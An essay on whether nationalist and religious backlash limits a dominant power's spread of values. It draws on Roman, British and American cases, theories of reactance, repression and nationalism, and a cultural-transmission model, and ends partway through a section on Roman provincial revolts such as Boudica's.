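# Nationalist and religious backlash as a limit on the spread of a dominant power's values

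## What the question means and how it can be tested

Nationalist and religious backlash is one kind of resistance to a dominant power's attempts to spread its laws, religion, language or political ideals among other peoples. Roman governors, British administrators and American officials all faced it, in forms ranging from petitions to armed revolt. Historians and political scientists disagree about how regularly it occurs. Many have written as though foreign rule creates its own opposition, which grows as the ruling power imposes more. Others point to long periods in which subject peoples paid their taxes, learned the ruler's language and did not rebel. This disagreement matters for judging how far a strong state can remake others and, more recently, whether persuasion or surveillance using artificial intelligence (AI) would weaken such resistance or provoke it.

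### Terms

A hegemon is a state strong enough to shape the rules and institutions of many others, whether or not it governs them. The United States is the usual modern example, and liberal and realist scholars of international relations both date its hegemony from 1945, according to *Influence and Hegemony* (2017). Value diffusion is the spread of a hegemon's moral, religious, legal or political norms to other societies, as when educated Indians in the nineteenth century adopted English ideas of representative government. A resemblance between two countries does not prove diffusion. In *Introduction: The International Diffusion of Liberalism*, Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006) define policy diffusion as occurring only when earlier choices in other countries systematically affect a government's decisions, which excludes a country that democratises for purely domestic reasons.

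Emulation is voluntary copying, and imposition is diffusion backed by force, law or penalties. Japan has experienced both. In the 1880s Japanese statesmen studied European constitutions and used Prussia's as the main model for their own. In 1946 American occupation officials drafted its replacement.

Many cases are harder to sort. Simmons and colleagues count economic pressure as coercion alongside physical force, and they observe that most theories of coercion assume that the weaker government would rather refuse. This is hard to check. They cite the political scientist Vreeland, who argues that governments often accept loans from the International Monetary Fund because they want an outside body to force reforms on them. Ikenberry and Kupchan (1990), in *Socialization and Hegemonic Power*, argue that foreign leaders come to share a hegemon's norms mainly after it has used coercive power.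 Following the sociologist Michael Mann, they distinguish pragmatic acceptance, where people comply because they see no realistic alternative, from normative acceptance, where people come to believe in the norms, so obedience alone is weak evidence that a value has spread.

Backlash is resistance that is caused by an attempt to spread values and leaves the target group more attached to its own identity, or more opposed to the hegemon, than before. In 167 BC, for example, the Seleucid king Antiochus IV banned Jewish observance in Judaea, which led to the Maccabean revolt and eventually an independent Jewish state. *Conceptualising backlash politics* (Alter and Zürn, 2020) uses a narrower definition, which requires, among other things, that a backlash movement aim to return to an earlier social condition. This fits many religious revivals, meaning organised returns to, or reforms of, a religious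 tradition, here in answer to foreign influence. It fits anticolonial nationalism badly, because a movement that demands an independent nation-state in a dependent territory often wants a state that has never existed. The wider definition covers both religious revivals and anticolonial nationalism.

### What three hegemons tried to spread

Rome was the strongest power in the Mediterranean by the middle of the second century BC and held its western provinces until the fifth century AD. It spread Roman law and citizenship, town life, the cult of the emperor and, in the west, Latin. It began with conquest, garrisons and taxes, then relied heavily on rewards. Local notables who took up Roman ways could gain office and citizenship, and in AD 212 the emperor Caracalla made citizens of nearly all the empire's free inhabitants. Roman governors generally left local gods alone, so people in a province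 could face heavy pressure over taxes but little over worship.

According to Ikenberry and Kupchan, Britain promoted free trade in nineteenth-century Europe and introduced liberalism in India. The East India Company, a trading corporation with its own army, began to govern Indian territory in the mid-eighteenth century. The Crown took over in 1858 and ruled until 1947. Britain also occupied Egypt in 1882. Its means of spreading its values included law codes, schools that taught in English, and Christian missions, which officials sometimes favoured and sometimes kept at a distance. Britain governed some territories directly, through its own officials, and others indirectly, through local princes or chiefs.

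After 1945 the United States promoted democratic government and an open, rule-based economic order, with very different degrees of force. Ikenberry and Kupchan write that American policy in Britain and France aimed to influence leaders' beliefs about international conduct. In occupied Germany and Japan it also aimed to change domestic institutions. An American policy statement of September 1945 called for the Japanese to become familiar with American history and culture. Elsewhere the United States used what Simmons and colleagues call carrots and sticks, including military support, access to American markets, conditions on loans and threats of force. Duck of Minerva's *Notes on Hegemony and Symbolic Capital* (2012), a post on an international relations blog, adds that the United States enlarged this order after the Cold War, and that the George W. Bush administration then tried to recast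 it along neoconservative lines and generally failed.

### Three ways in which resistance can set a limit

The clearest limit is the hegemon's expulsion, but even then the cause of its departure is open to dispute. In *Imperial Rule and the Politics of Nationalism*, a study of the French empire, Lawrence separates nationalist mobilisation from decolonisation because historians still argue over whether nationalist movements won independence or European governments began the process themselves. A departing power's values may also remain, as in the many former British colonies that kept English-style courts.

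Resistance can also produce restraint, where the hegemon stays but asks for less. British troops crushed the Indian rebellion of 1857, yet the Crown afterwards disclaimed any wish to impose Christian belief on its Indian subjects. Lisbeth Zimmermann studied a milder case in Guatemala, where outsiders promoted children's rights, access to public information and an international commission against impunity. Their efforts set off domestic disputes, which led them to change how they promoted these norms. Guatemalans had more room to adapt a norm when its international wording was loose. Restraint may also come before any clash. *Anticipating backfire*, a theoretical account of repression, proposes that leaders weigh the public reaction before they move against peaceful protesters, who tend to resemble the general population more than violent rebels do.

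In selective adoption, people accept some of the hegemon's values and refuse others. In 1945 the Senegalese deputy Léopold Sédar Senghor, whom Lawrence quotes, urged his fellow Africans to "assimilate, do not be assimilated". Acharya (2004) argues in *How ideas spread* that most encounters with foreign norms end in selective adoption. He compared two international norms within the Association of Southeast Asian Nations and found that the outcome depended on how well local actors could rework each norm to fit their existing beliefs. *Neither convergence nor resistance* applies a similar idea to China's Digital Silk Road, a programme of technology projects abroad. It sorts the dealings of Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines with the programme by whether foreign or local influence prevailed. Nearly every imported idea changes a little on arrival, so selective adoption counts as a limit only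 where one can name the value that people refused.

A crushed revolt can therefore still limit the spread of a dominant power's values, even if it expels no one. It may frighten the next governor into leaving the temples alone, or convince the rebels' neighbours that loyal members of the community reject certain foreign customs.

### The proportionality claim

The proportionality claim holds that, other things being equal, more imposition on a group causes correspondingly more resistance from it. A weak version requires only that resistance rise whenever imposition does. A strict version holds that twice the imposition brings twice the resistance. Few historians mean anything so exact, but "correspondingly" does require resistance to rise steadily over the whole range of imposition. The claim fails if resistance stays flat until imposition crosses some threshold and then rises sharply, or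 if it rises at first but falls once imposition becomes severe enough to suppress it.

Neither imposition nor resistance has a natural unit. Imposition varies in extent (how many people it affects and how much of their lives), speed, and target (religion, language, taxes or legal status). Resistance varies in frequency, scale, duration and aim. There is no common scale for comparing a tax rise spread over thirty years with a sudden ban on a religious rite, or a week of riots with a ten-year boycott. In practice, a researcher can test the claim along only one dimension at a time, and it may hold for religion but fail for taxes.

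The aims of resistance are a particular problem for testing because they can differ widely inside a single empire, as Lawrence describes for the French empire in 1945. Ho Chi Minh had declared Vietnam independent, and a new Independence Party was organising demonstrations in Morocco. Political leaders in Martinique, Guadeloupe, Guiana and Réunion wanted their territories to become French departments. These four territories were among the oldest French colonies, with some of the longest exposure to French law and language, and their leaders responded to inequality by demanding fuller inclusion. On a simple reading of the proportionality claim, they should have led the movement for independence.

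Lawrence's broader target is the view that imperial rule "cannot help but generate the nationalist forces" that drive it out, as the historian Roger Owen puts it. She objects that such accounts predict far more revolt than took place. Mobilisation was patchy, with long periods of little activity. People at the time did not foresee it either. In November 1942, little more than a year before Moroccans founded the Independence Party, French officials there reported that attachment to France was "deeper and more sincere than ever", though they may have been flattering themselves. Her point about method still holds. Anyone who studies only the colonies that revolted will find imposition behind every revolt and miss the places where similar imposition led to none.

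### Four conditions of resistance

Those quiet places are less puzzling if imposition is only one cause of backlash. Researchers commonly look for grievance, shared identity, organisation and opportunity as the conditions behind collective resistance. All four appear in *Why Men Rebel Redux* (Gurr, 2011), in which the political scientist Ted Robert Gurr looks back on his 1970 book.

Gurr's original theory centred on grievance, which he called relative deprivation, the gap between the goods and conditions of life people feel entitled to and those they think they can get and keep. He later thought he had said too little about shared identity, which determines whose injuries a person treats as their own. On organisation, he largely conceded to his critic Charles Tilly, who held that political action stems most immediately from whether and how people are organised. Opportunity depends on how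 able the government is to repress anger or channel it elsewhere.

Scholars disagree about how much grievance contributes to civil war. *Horizontal Inequalities and Ethno-nationalist Civil War* (2011) reports near-consensus that poverty, weak state institutions and remote terrain help to explain where civil wars begin, and widespread suspicion of explanations based on grievance. If the sceptics are right, the proportionality claim is immediately in doubt, because imposition affects people first by angering them.

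Imposing a dominant power's values affects people's shared identity and their opportunity to organize and revolt, as well as their anger, and not always in the same direction. A ban on native-language schools angers parents but also closes the buildings where they might have met. A colonial college brings students from distant districts together in one classroom with a common language, which may give them an identity they did not share before. A new garrison adds to the grievance but takes away the opportunity to revolt. Anger could therefore rise in proportion to imposition without revolt doing the same.

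### Why raw comparisons mislead

A correlation between imposition and resistance across provinces or colonies is hard to interpret because rulers decide how much to impose with resistance in mind. They impose less where they expect trouble and clamp down where it has begun.

An invented empire has two provinces, Upland and Coast. With no decrees from the governor, Upland, which has armed clans, would see ten riots a year and Coast would see none. Each decree against local custom causes two more riots a year in either province. The governor knows Upland's reputation, so he issues one decree there and four in Coast. Upland now has twelve riots a year and Coast has eight. A historian who has only these totals sees that the province with more decrees had fewer riots, and wrongly concludes that each extra decree prevents about 1.3 riots a year when it actually causes two.

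Now suppose that decrees cause no riots. Upland has its usual ten riots, Coast has none, and the governor punishes disorder by issuing five decrees in Upland and one in Coast. The historian wrongly concludes that each extra decree causes 2.5 riots.

| Invented case | Province | Riots without decrees | Decrees | Riots observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governor avoids trouble; each decree causes two riots | Upland | 10 | 1 | 12 |
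| | Coast | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Governor punishes trouble; decrees cause no riots | Upland | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| | Coast | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The decrees that the cautious governor never dared to issue in Upland are a limit on diffusion, of the kind called restraint above, but they do not appear in any count of riots. Cultural distance also complicates the test. Ikenberry and Kupchan suggest that American policy was more ambitious in Germany and Japan partly because the norms there were so far from American ones. When a hegemon imposes most on the societies least like its own, a researcher cannot easily tell whether people are resisting the pressure or the unfamiliar values.

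Research on a related question, whether dissent causes repression, shows how large the problem is. Ritter and Conrad (2016), in *Preventing and Responding to Dissent*, describe two filters that act before anyone records an event. Governments use curfews, surveillance and arrests to stop protests from forming, so the groups that protest anyway are unusually determined. Other groups expect punishment and stay at home, which leaves neither dissent nor repression to observe. To get round both filters, Ritter and Conrad used rainfall as an instrument, meaning something that alters dissent and affects repression only through dissent. People are less likely to join a protest in the rain, but police follow orders in any weather. They matched rainfall to daily records of protest and repression in African provinces from 1990 to 2012 and in American states from 1974 to 1995.

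The figures below come from a later correction, Ritter and Monroe (2024), published under Conrad's newer surname. In Africa, the raw estimate of the effect of dissent on repression was 0.233, clearly positive. With the rainfall method it became −0.088, statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the American states the estimate changed little, from 0.251 to 0.297. Within Africa, the effect disappeared in non-democracies, where preventive repression is more likely, but remained in democracies. The positive results deserve some caution because in the American states and the African democracies the main rainfall measure is associated with slightly *more* dissent, the opposite of what the method assumes. The African estimate that disappeared does not have this problem.

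Historians can look for a natural experiment, a historical accident that exposed similar people to different policies, so that their later behaviour can be compared. If a governor had assigned decrees by lot across a hundred provinces, comparing the number of revolts under each decree would give a roughly correct estimate of the decrees' effects. But governors seldom chose policies at random, and colonial rulers often suppressed opposition before it became revolt. The French, as Lawrence notes, jailed activists and repressed movements while they were still forming. Under such rulers, a province may have been quiet because people were content or because they were afraid, and counting revolts cannot distinguish between the two.

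## Theories of when imposed values provoke resistance

A province may be quiet because its people are contented or because they are frightened. Theories of resistance differ on which to expect because they focus on different effects of pressure. Psychologists start with how individuals react to losing a freedom. Scholars of civil conflict weigh people's anger against their fear. Historians of nationalism look at the schools, newspapers and government offices through which colonial subjects came to see themselves as a nation, and economists have modelled how parents pass an identity on to their children. The proportionality claim fits some of these accounts much better than others.

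### Psychological reactance

In *A Theory of Psychological Reactance* (1966), the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed that people feel an unpleasant agitation, which he called reactance, when someone threatens or removes a freedom they believed they had. They want the freedom back, and the forbidden option becomes more attractive to them. In an early experiment by Brehm and colleagues, students rated music records and expected to choose one to keep. When students learned that the record they had ranked third was unavailable, they tended to rate it more highly than before. Laws can have a similar effect. After the Miami area banned phosphate detergents in the early 1970s, Michael Mazis and colleagues found that shoppers there had a higher opinion of them than shoppers in Tampa, who could still buy them.

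Brehm expected reactance to increase with the importance of the freedom, the number of freedoms at stake and the strength of the threat. His account comes closest of all to the proportionality claim, although reactance rises more steeply for some targets than for others. A ban on a central religious rite should provoke far more reactance than a new system of weights and measures.

The theory also implies that reactance should fade. People react to losing a freedom they thought they had, so a ban imposed before they were born should anger them less than it angered their parents. Brehm and Camille Wortman argued in 1975 that people who expect to be in control first fight a loss of control, but eventually give up if nothing they do makes a difference. Prolonged imposition could therefore end in apathy.

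Reactance is a theory of individual feeling, and most of the evidence for it covers minutes or months. It explains why people feel aggrieved but explains little about how they organise, so it cannot predict whether ten thousand resentful people will start a boycott or only complain in private.

### The inverted U

In the original 1970 version of his theory of relative deprivation, Gurr proposed that coercion makes dissidents angrier, but that beyond some high level it frightens them into staying at home. Resistance therefore rises with repression and then falls, forming an inverted U on a graph.

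In the 1980s the political scientist Edward Muller derived the same curve from the risks and benefits of rebelling. Where a government represses little, people can petition or vote, so they have no good reason to risk their lives in a revolt. Where it represses severely, any opposition is dangerous and hopeless. In between, the government blocks peaceful opposition but is not strong enough to rule out rebellion, so rebellion becomes the best remaining option for some people. In a comparison of countries published in 1985, Muller found the most deaths from political violence at intermediate levels of repression.

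An invented example shows how anger and fear combine. Suppose repression runs from 0 to 1, the share of people who are angry equals the level of repression, and the share of angry people who dare to act equals 1 minus that level. At a repression level of 0.2, 16% of the population resists. At 0.5 the figure is 25%, and at 0.8 it is 16% again. The same proportion of the population resists at 0.2 and 0.8, even though four times as many people are angry at 0.8. A researcher who studied only rulers below 0.5 would find that resistance always rises with repression, and would wrongly extend the pattern to harsher regimes.

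The inverted U describes repression, which is different from imposing values, so it applies to the spread of values only to the extent that a ruler backs it with force. A ruler can change a society a great deal with hardly any policing, for example by requiring a foreign language for government jobs, or can shoot tax rioters while leaving local customs alone.

The evidence for the curve is also mixed. In a 1987 review, the political scientist Mark Lichbach described studies in which repression raised dissent, lowered it, or did each at different levels. He suggested that consistency matters more than severity, because a government that alternates between concessions and crackdowns encourages its opponents to keep trying. He also expected repression of peaceful protest to push some protesters towards violence. Another problem is that the inverted U can explain almost any quiet country after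 the fact, since repression there can be described as either too light to provoke people or heavy enough to silence them. To test the curve, a researcher has to decide what counts as severe before looking at the revolts.

### Nationalism built from the ruler's own tools

Anger and fear help explain when people act, but not why a Javanese clerk would act on behalf of Sumatrans he had never met. Benedict Anderson, a political scientist who specialised in Indonesia, tried to explain this in *Imagined Communities* (1983). He defined a nation as a political community that its members imagine as limited and sovereign. They have to imagine it because they will never meet most of their compatriots. The anthropologist Thomas Hylland Eriksen, writing in Breuilly's *Benedict Anderson's Imagined Communities* (2016), a symposium on the book's influence, warns that many readers confuse "imagined" with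 "imaginary", although Anderson thought nations were real.

Anderson's explanation of nationalism begins with what he called print capitalism. Printers and publishers wanted large markets, so they sold books and newspapers in languages that many people could read. Someone who read a newspaper each morning could picture thousands of strangers reading the same stories about the same places. According to Anderson, nationalism first became a political force in the Americas, among colonists of European descent. They shared a religion and a language with the empires they left, so their revolts are hard to explain as a reaction to rulers imposing alien values.

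In Asia and Africa, colonial schools did much to form national identities. In the Dutch East Indies, the ablest pupils from many islands and peoples met in colleges in a few cities, where they shared textbooks, a language of instruction and the prospect of a junior post. Because their schoolmates came from every part of the colony but not from outside it, they imagined a nation with the colony's borders. In a chapter added in 1991, Anderson described how the census sorted subjects into fixed categories, maps gave the territory a recognisable outline, and museums and restored monuments gave it an ancient past. Officials created these to govern, and nationalists later used them to claim the country.

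Anderson called the graduates of these schools bilingual intelligentsias. Adam Groves explains in a 2008 student essay for E-International Relations that they could read about European and American nations in the ruler's language, but the colonial regime denied them positions of power. Julius Nyerere of Tanzania and Kwame Nkrumah of Ghana had both studied abroad. On this account, resistance should grow with schooling, print and administration, after a delay of perhaps a generation, and its leaders should come from the people who know the ruler's culture best. Harsh rule with few schools might provoke many local revolts but no nationalist movement. But schooling cannot be enough on its own, since the old French colonies that asked in 1945 to become departments had long experience of French education. Lawrence's argument that leaders turned to independence when France would not grant them equal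 rights would help explain why schooling led to resistance in some colonies and not others.

The Indian political theorist Partha Chatterjee objected that Anderson had left colonised peoples with nothing of their own to imagine. If they could only choose among national models from Europe and the Americas, he wrote in *The Nation and its Fragments* (1993), "even our imaginations must remain forever colonised". He argued that nationalists divided social life into two domains. In the outer domain of the state, the economy and technology, they accepted that the West was stronger and set out to learn from it. They refused to let the colonial state interfere in the inner domain of religion, language, art and family life.

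Nationalists made opposite demands in the two domains. In the outer domain they wanted colonial officials to stop treating them differently. In Groves's example, the Algerian leader Emir Khalid used France's own talk of assimilation to demand equal rights for Muslims. In the inner domain they insisted on being different, although they did not simply preserve old customs. Chatterjee, whose main evidence came from Bengal, described new kinds of novel, drama and schooling that were modern without being Western. He dated this cultural movement well before the political struggle for independence, so a history based only on riots and petitions would miss its beginning.

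Chatterjee also proposed that the better colonised people became at copying Western methods in the outer domain, the more they felt the need to keep their inner culture distinct. This resembles the proportionality claim, except that voluntary emulation can provoke resistance just as force can. It also implies that the target of a policy matters more than the penalty attached to it. A law on marriage should meet fiercer opposition than a law on company accounts, even if both carry the same fine.

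Chatterjee's division is easier to apply with hindsight. Schooling, for example, belongs to both domains because it trains clerks for the state and teaches children a language, so an analyst could assign it to whichever domain fits the reaction. Anderson's argument is easier to check because historians can count schools and newspapers. Eriksen suggests that Africa, which Anderson did not discuss, would have been a good place to test it, since many African countries have a large number of local languages and use a colonial one as a common language.

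Some historians doubt that conditions inside each colony explain much of the timing of resistance. In his introduction to *Rethinking Nationalism* (2022), a forum of short essays by twelve historians, Michael Goebel reports wide agreement that the nation-state was part of global processes from the start, rather than arising within single societies and then spreading as a template. One contributor, Richard Drayton, argues that by the end of the Second World War nationalism and state-making were in practice the only ideological options left. If he is right, lightly and heavily governed colonies would have turned to nationalism at about the same time, which would count against any theory that ties resistance to how much was imposed locally.

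### How parents pass on an identity

Before there can be a nationalist movement or a religious revival, enough children have to grow up with the identity in question. In *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences* (2001), Bisin and Verdier model how this happens. A child whose parents have some trait, such as a religion, can acquire it in two ways. With probability *d*, the parents' own teaching succeeds. If it fails, the child copies someone chosen at random from the surrounding society, where a share *q* of people have the trait. The probability that the child keeps the parents' trait is therefore

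P = d + (1 − d)q.

Teaching takes effort. In a simple version of the model it costs d²/2, so each further increase in *d* costs more than the last. The stake, V, is how much more the parents value a child who shares their trait than one who does not. Bisin and Verdier also call it "cultural intolerance". Parents choose the *d* that makes PV − d²/2 as large as possible. A small increase in *d* raises P by (1 − q) times as much, which is worth (1 − q)V to them, and its cost is *d*. They stop where the benefit and the cost are equal:

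d = (1 − q)V.

Putting this back into the first equation gives

P = q + (1 − q)²V.

Bisin and Verdier describe family and society as substitutes in passing on values. Children whose neighbours share their parents' values can learn much of them outside the home. Parents in a small minority can't rely on this, so they teach more at home.

Suppose a government closes a minority's schools and brings in outside teachers, which cuts *q* from 0.2 to 0.1. The numbers here are hypothetical.

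| Strength of identity | Share with the trait, q | Parental effort, d | Chance the child keeps the trait, P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker (V = 0.5) | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.520 |
| | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.505 |
| Stronger (V = 0.9) | 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.776 |
| | 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.829 |

After the policy, parents try harder to pass on their identity, whether they hold it weakly or strongly. If they hold it weakly, their extra effort makes up for only part of what the child no longer picks up outside the home, so the policy erodes the identity. If they hold it strongly, their effort more than makes up for that loss, and the identity grows stronger.

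To find where one result gives way to the other, take the slope of P with respect to *q*, which is 1 − 2(1 − q)V. If the slope is negative, a small cut in *q* raises P. This happens when

V > 1/(2(1 − q)).

At q = 0.2, the stake V must exceed 0.625. Because d = (1 − q)V, the condition is the same as d > 1/2, so backlash begins when the parents' own teaching succeeds more than half the time.

If V is no higher than 1, which keeps *d* a valid probability at every value of *q*, a small cut in *q* can cause backlash only when *q* is below one half. The model therefore suits a minority inside a larger society better than it suits most colonies. Fouka (2016), in *Backlash*, found that German-Americans reacted more strongly to bans on German in schools where they were a smaller share of the local population, as the model predicts. In most colonies, the rulers were a tiny minority, and a slightly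 more English curriculum would hardly change whom an Indian villager's child met. A boarding school that completely replaced the child's surroundings could still backfire. If it cut *q* from 0.8 to 0, P would rise for any V above about 0.83.

The model supports the proportionality claim if resistance means parental effort. Effort rises by V times the cut in *q*, so within any one group, doubling the cut doubles the extra effort. If resistance means that more children keep the identity, the claim fails for every group with a low V. Neither definition measures revolt, since a child who keeps the parents' religion may never think of fighting the government.

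In *Resisting Education* (2024), Carvalho, Koyama and Williams add a school that promotes the mainstream trait. When a child's parents fail to pass on their own trait, the school passes on the mainstream one with some probability. When this probability is close to zero, their condition for backlash reduces to the one above. For identities of middling strength, the outcome depends on the school's probability of success. For a group with 20% of the population and V = 0.6, the threshold is one third. Schooling makes the group's children slightly less likely to keep their trait below that threshold and slightly more likely above it.

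In a computer example by Carvalho and colleagues, schools that push the mainstream trait as hard as they can win fewer converts than schools whose pressure is adjusted over time, but more than neutral schools. People outside the mainstream care intensely about their trait in this example (V = 0.99), and mainstream people care little about theirs (V = 0.1). The mainstream trait settles at about 9% of the population if schools are culturally neutral, 20% if they push as hard as they can, and 36% if the policymaker keeps adjusting the pressure to get the best result. Carvalho and colleagues also prove that some level of pressure always beats neutrality, and that no level eliminates the other trait, because parents work harder to pass it on as it becomes rarer. These results cover only what individuals do, such as teaching at home or leaving school early. When a community can open its own schools,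 more pressure can drive families into them and produce a stronger backlash. Because people resist, a policymaker in this model who wants the most converts will often demand less of them.

All of this depends on family and society being substitutes. Bisin and Verdier also consider a case they call "It takes a village to raise a child", where parents' teaching works only if the child also meets a role model who shares the trait. Cutting *q* from 0.2 to 0.1 then reduces P from 0.223 to 0.107, even with V = 0.9, because parents have less reason to try when fewer people outside the home share the trait. No value of V up to 1 produces backlash in this version, and a trait that becomes rare enough dies out. This version seems reasonable for a language that children need to practise with other children. There is also some evidence that family and society are substitutes. In *Economic Models of Identity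 Formation and Cultural Transmission* (2026), Bisin and Verdier cite work on a British survey of ethnic minorities, which found that intense ethnic and religious identities generally formed through a wish to be distinctive, which grows as the trait becomes less common.

### When the policy changes the stake

So far V has stayed fixed, but a ban may also change how much parents care about passing on their identity. In their survey, Bisin and Verdier describe Mexican adolescents in California who held more firmly to their ethnic identity in reaction to a 1994 ballot measure that would have denied public services to undocumented immigrants. In a model of racial identity in the same survey, hostility from outsiders makes a strong group identity useful as a defence, so parents have more reason to pass it on. In that model, more contact between two groups weakens such identities where hostility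 is rare and strengthens them where it is common.

Small changes in V can reverse the earlier results. With V = 0.5, the cut in *q* lowered P from 0.520 to 0.505. If the insult also raises V to just 0.52, P ends up slightly higher than it began, and at V = 0.6 it reaches 0.586. If identity is very weak, the policy backfires only after a much larger shock. Starting from V = 0.2, the stake has to rise by about 40%. Reactance and humiliation in front of one's children are two reasons a ban might raise V.

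Rewards can have the opposite effect. Suppose the government that cuts *q* to 0.1 also opens well-paid posts to people who adopt its culture, and parents come to care a little less, so that their V falls from 0.9 to 0.8. P then falls from 0.776 to 0.748, whereas the cut alone would have raised it to 0.829. Rome's offers of office and citizenship to local notables may have worked this way.

Letting the stake move in either direction makes the model more realistic but harder to refute. Nobody observes V directly, so an analyst who chooses its value after seeing the outcome can explain any result. A fair test would measure attachment before the policy begins, for example by how often members of a group married outsiders or attended their own churches.

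Fouka (2023) concludes in *Language policies in education and the possibility of identity backlash* that nation-building through schools is more likely to succeed when its goals are attainable, the returns to education and to the majority identity are high, and enforcement is strict. High returns should lower the stake. Strict enforcement is more disputed, because it should reduce resistance on the falling side of the inverted U, but reactance theory predicts that a stricter ban will provoke more resistance, at least until people give up hope. The table lists what each account predicts and what evidence would count against it.

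| Account | Predicted relation between imposition and resistance | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Reactance | Resistance rises with the threat, fastest for valued freedoms that people thought they had, and may fade if they give up hope | People who lose a valued freedom become no more attached to it than similar people who keep it |
| Inverted U | Resistance rises with repression up to a severe level, then falls | With "severe" defined in advance, resistance rises, or falls, over the whole range |
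| Anderson on print, schools and the census | Nationalism follows the spread of these tools after a delay, led by educated people whom the regime excludes from power | Nationalist movements appear just as early and strongly where there were few schools, newspapers or officials |
| Chatterjee on the inner domain | Resistance depends on the target and is strongest over religion, language and family | Nationalists accept colonial control of religion and family life but fight equally intrusive changes to administration |
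| Cultural transmission with a fixed stake | Parents' effort always rises, but more children keep the identity only where the stake is high | Under the same policy, groups with strong attachment beforehand lose more of their children than weakly attached groups |
| Cultural transmission with a stake that rises under attack | A hostile policy can strengthen even a fairly weak identity | A hostile ban and a neutral change that cuts contact equally have the same effect on how many children keep the identity |

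## Roman provincial revolts in texts and archaeology

Rome governed dozens of peoples for centuries through broadly similar taxes, levies and officials, so historians can compare many revolts and quiet periods across its provinces. Almost every surviving account, however, comes from writers who sided with the empire. Excavation can check what they wrote about dates, building and destruction, but it reveals much less about motives.

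### Dyson's second generation

In articles published in 1971 and 1975, the American classicist Stephen Dyson argued that revolts often broke out in the second generation after conquest, when Rome tightened its administration and disrupted local practice. *Native Insurgency in the Western Roman Empire*, a paper in the student journal *Philomathes*, sets out his reasoning. Contact with Rome at first enriched native rulers, who traded for luxury goods and received Roman help against their neighbours. Taxes, conscription, garrisons and settlers came later, by which time young men had grown up without knowing the early benefits. The leader who united the discontented was usually a noble who knew the Romans well and had often served in their auxiliary troops, the army's non-citizen units. Rebels had the best chance of surprise when a civil war or a distant campaign drew the legions away.

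Unlike the proportionality claim, Dyson's thesis attributes revolts more to the speed of change than to the amount. The table gives rough intervals between Roman conquest or annexation and some of the best-known revolts, with the complaints that ancient writers recorded.

| Revolt | Years since Rome took control | Complaints in the ancient accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Gaul under Vercingetorix, 52 BC | 3, counting from when Caesar thought Gaul pacified | Execution of a chief; fear of losing Gallic rights and laws |
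| Pannonia and Dalmatia, AD 6–9 | About 15 | Tribute and bad administration |
| Germany under Arminius, AD 9 | 15 to 20 | The governor's haste, his orders and his demands for money |
| Treveri and Aedui in Gaul, AD 21 | About 70 | Taxes, debt and a cruel governor |
| Frisians, AD 28 | About 40 | Excessive tribute |
| Britain under Boudica, AD 60–61 | 17 | Seizures, debts, abuse, colonists and conscription |
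| Judaea, AD 66–73 | 60 | Misrule by Roman officials |
| Batavians on the lower Rhine, AD 69–70 | About 80, mostly as allies | Brutal conscription |
| Judaea, AD 132–136 | 126 | A Roman colony and temple in Jerusalem |

Britain, Germany and the Balkans fit Dyson's timing well. Vercingetorix rebelled too early, since his followers were the people Caesar had conquered, and the Gallic rebels of AD 21 were too late, since they were at least the grandchildren of those people. A list of revolts also leaves out places such as Noricum, roughly modern Austria, which had no known revolt in its second generation under Roman rule.

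Kreiner (2020), in *Win, Lose, or Draw*, a doctoral dissertation on resistance in the early empire, finds that mass revolts were largely confined to the first fifty years of Roman rule over a region. Kreiner concludes that the institutions ancient writers blamed could not have caused revolts by themselves, because Rome kept those institutions for centuries while revolts died away. Provincials resisted the census en masse in Gaul in 13–12 BC, in Judaea in AD 6 and in Rough Cilicia, on the southern coast of Turkey, in about AD 36. In all three places, Rome or its local ally lacked firm control or had begun the census too soon. Many of the eleven anti-tax episodes in the dissertation took place in wartime, when the army took recruits and supplies on top of the usual taxes.

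These findings fit poorly with the claim that backlash is proportional to intrusion. A census that set off a revolt in a province's first years caused no trouble a century later, although it was just as intrusive. People may have stopped minding it, as reactance theory would predict for those who had never lived without it, or they may have learned to fear the consequences of rebellion.

### Arminius and the pace of change

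Arminius, a noble of the Cherusci in northern Germany, held Roman citizenship and had fought for Rome. In AD 9 he led the ambush that destroyed three legions under the governor Quinctilius Varus. Cassius Dio, a Greek-speaking senator writing about two centuries later, gives the account closest to Dyson's thesis. As translated in Livius' *Cassius Dio on the Teutoburg Forest*, he describes Roman soldiers wintering in scattered districts, new towns, and Germans growing used to markets and peaceful assemblies. While they gave up their old customs gradually, they "were becoming different without knowing it". Varus then tried to change them faster, gave them orders as if they were slaves, and exacted money from them.

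Archaeology supports the peaceful part of this story. At Waldgirmes, east of the Rhine, excavators found a Roman town begun around 4 BC, with a forum, pieces of a gilded bronze statue, and locally made pottery among the Roman wares. Before the excavation, many scholars doubted that Rome had founded any towns so far into Germany.

Dio's explanation cannot separate the effect of the pace of change from the effects of insults and taxes, because Varus increased all three together. In *Cassius Dio on the Revolt of Bar Kokhba*, the historian Benjamin Isaac compares Roman revolts and adds that Velleius Paterculus, who had served alongside Arminius, blamed the introduction of Roman courts. Fear also helps explain the earlier calm. Dio says the Germans avoided open revolt because they could see many Roman troops. Instead, they feigned obedience and drew Varus deep into their country.

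Nowitzki, in *Cass. Dio 56,18-19*, a teaching commentary from Hamburg, notes that Dio blames the revolt squarely on Varus's arrogance. Johnston (2019), in *Rewriting Caesar*, argues that Dio's whole picture of the northern peoples served his views on Roman imperialism, which he had formed partly as a provincial governor. Dio may therefore have believed that a more tactful governor would have kept the peace.

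### Boudica: money, land and a temple

Prasutagus, king of the Iceni in eastern England and a client of Rome, died about AD 60. He had named the emperor Nero as an heir alongside his daughters, hoping this would protect his kingdom. According to the Roman historian Tacitus, who wrote about half a century later, the Romans plundered it anyway. They flogged the king's widow, Boudica, raped her daughters and took the estates of the leading Iceni.

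The neighbouring Trinovantes had their own reasons for joining Boudica. According to the extract from Tacitus posted by the University of North Carolina, army veterans settled at Camulodunum (modern Colchester) drove people from their homes and farms and called them captives and slaves. The Britons saw the town's temple to the deified emperor Claudius as "a citadel … of perpetual tyranny", and the men chosen as its priests had to spend their fortunes on it. Elsewhere Tacitus says that Britons also resented conscription.

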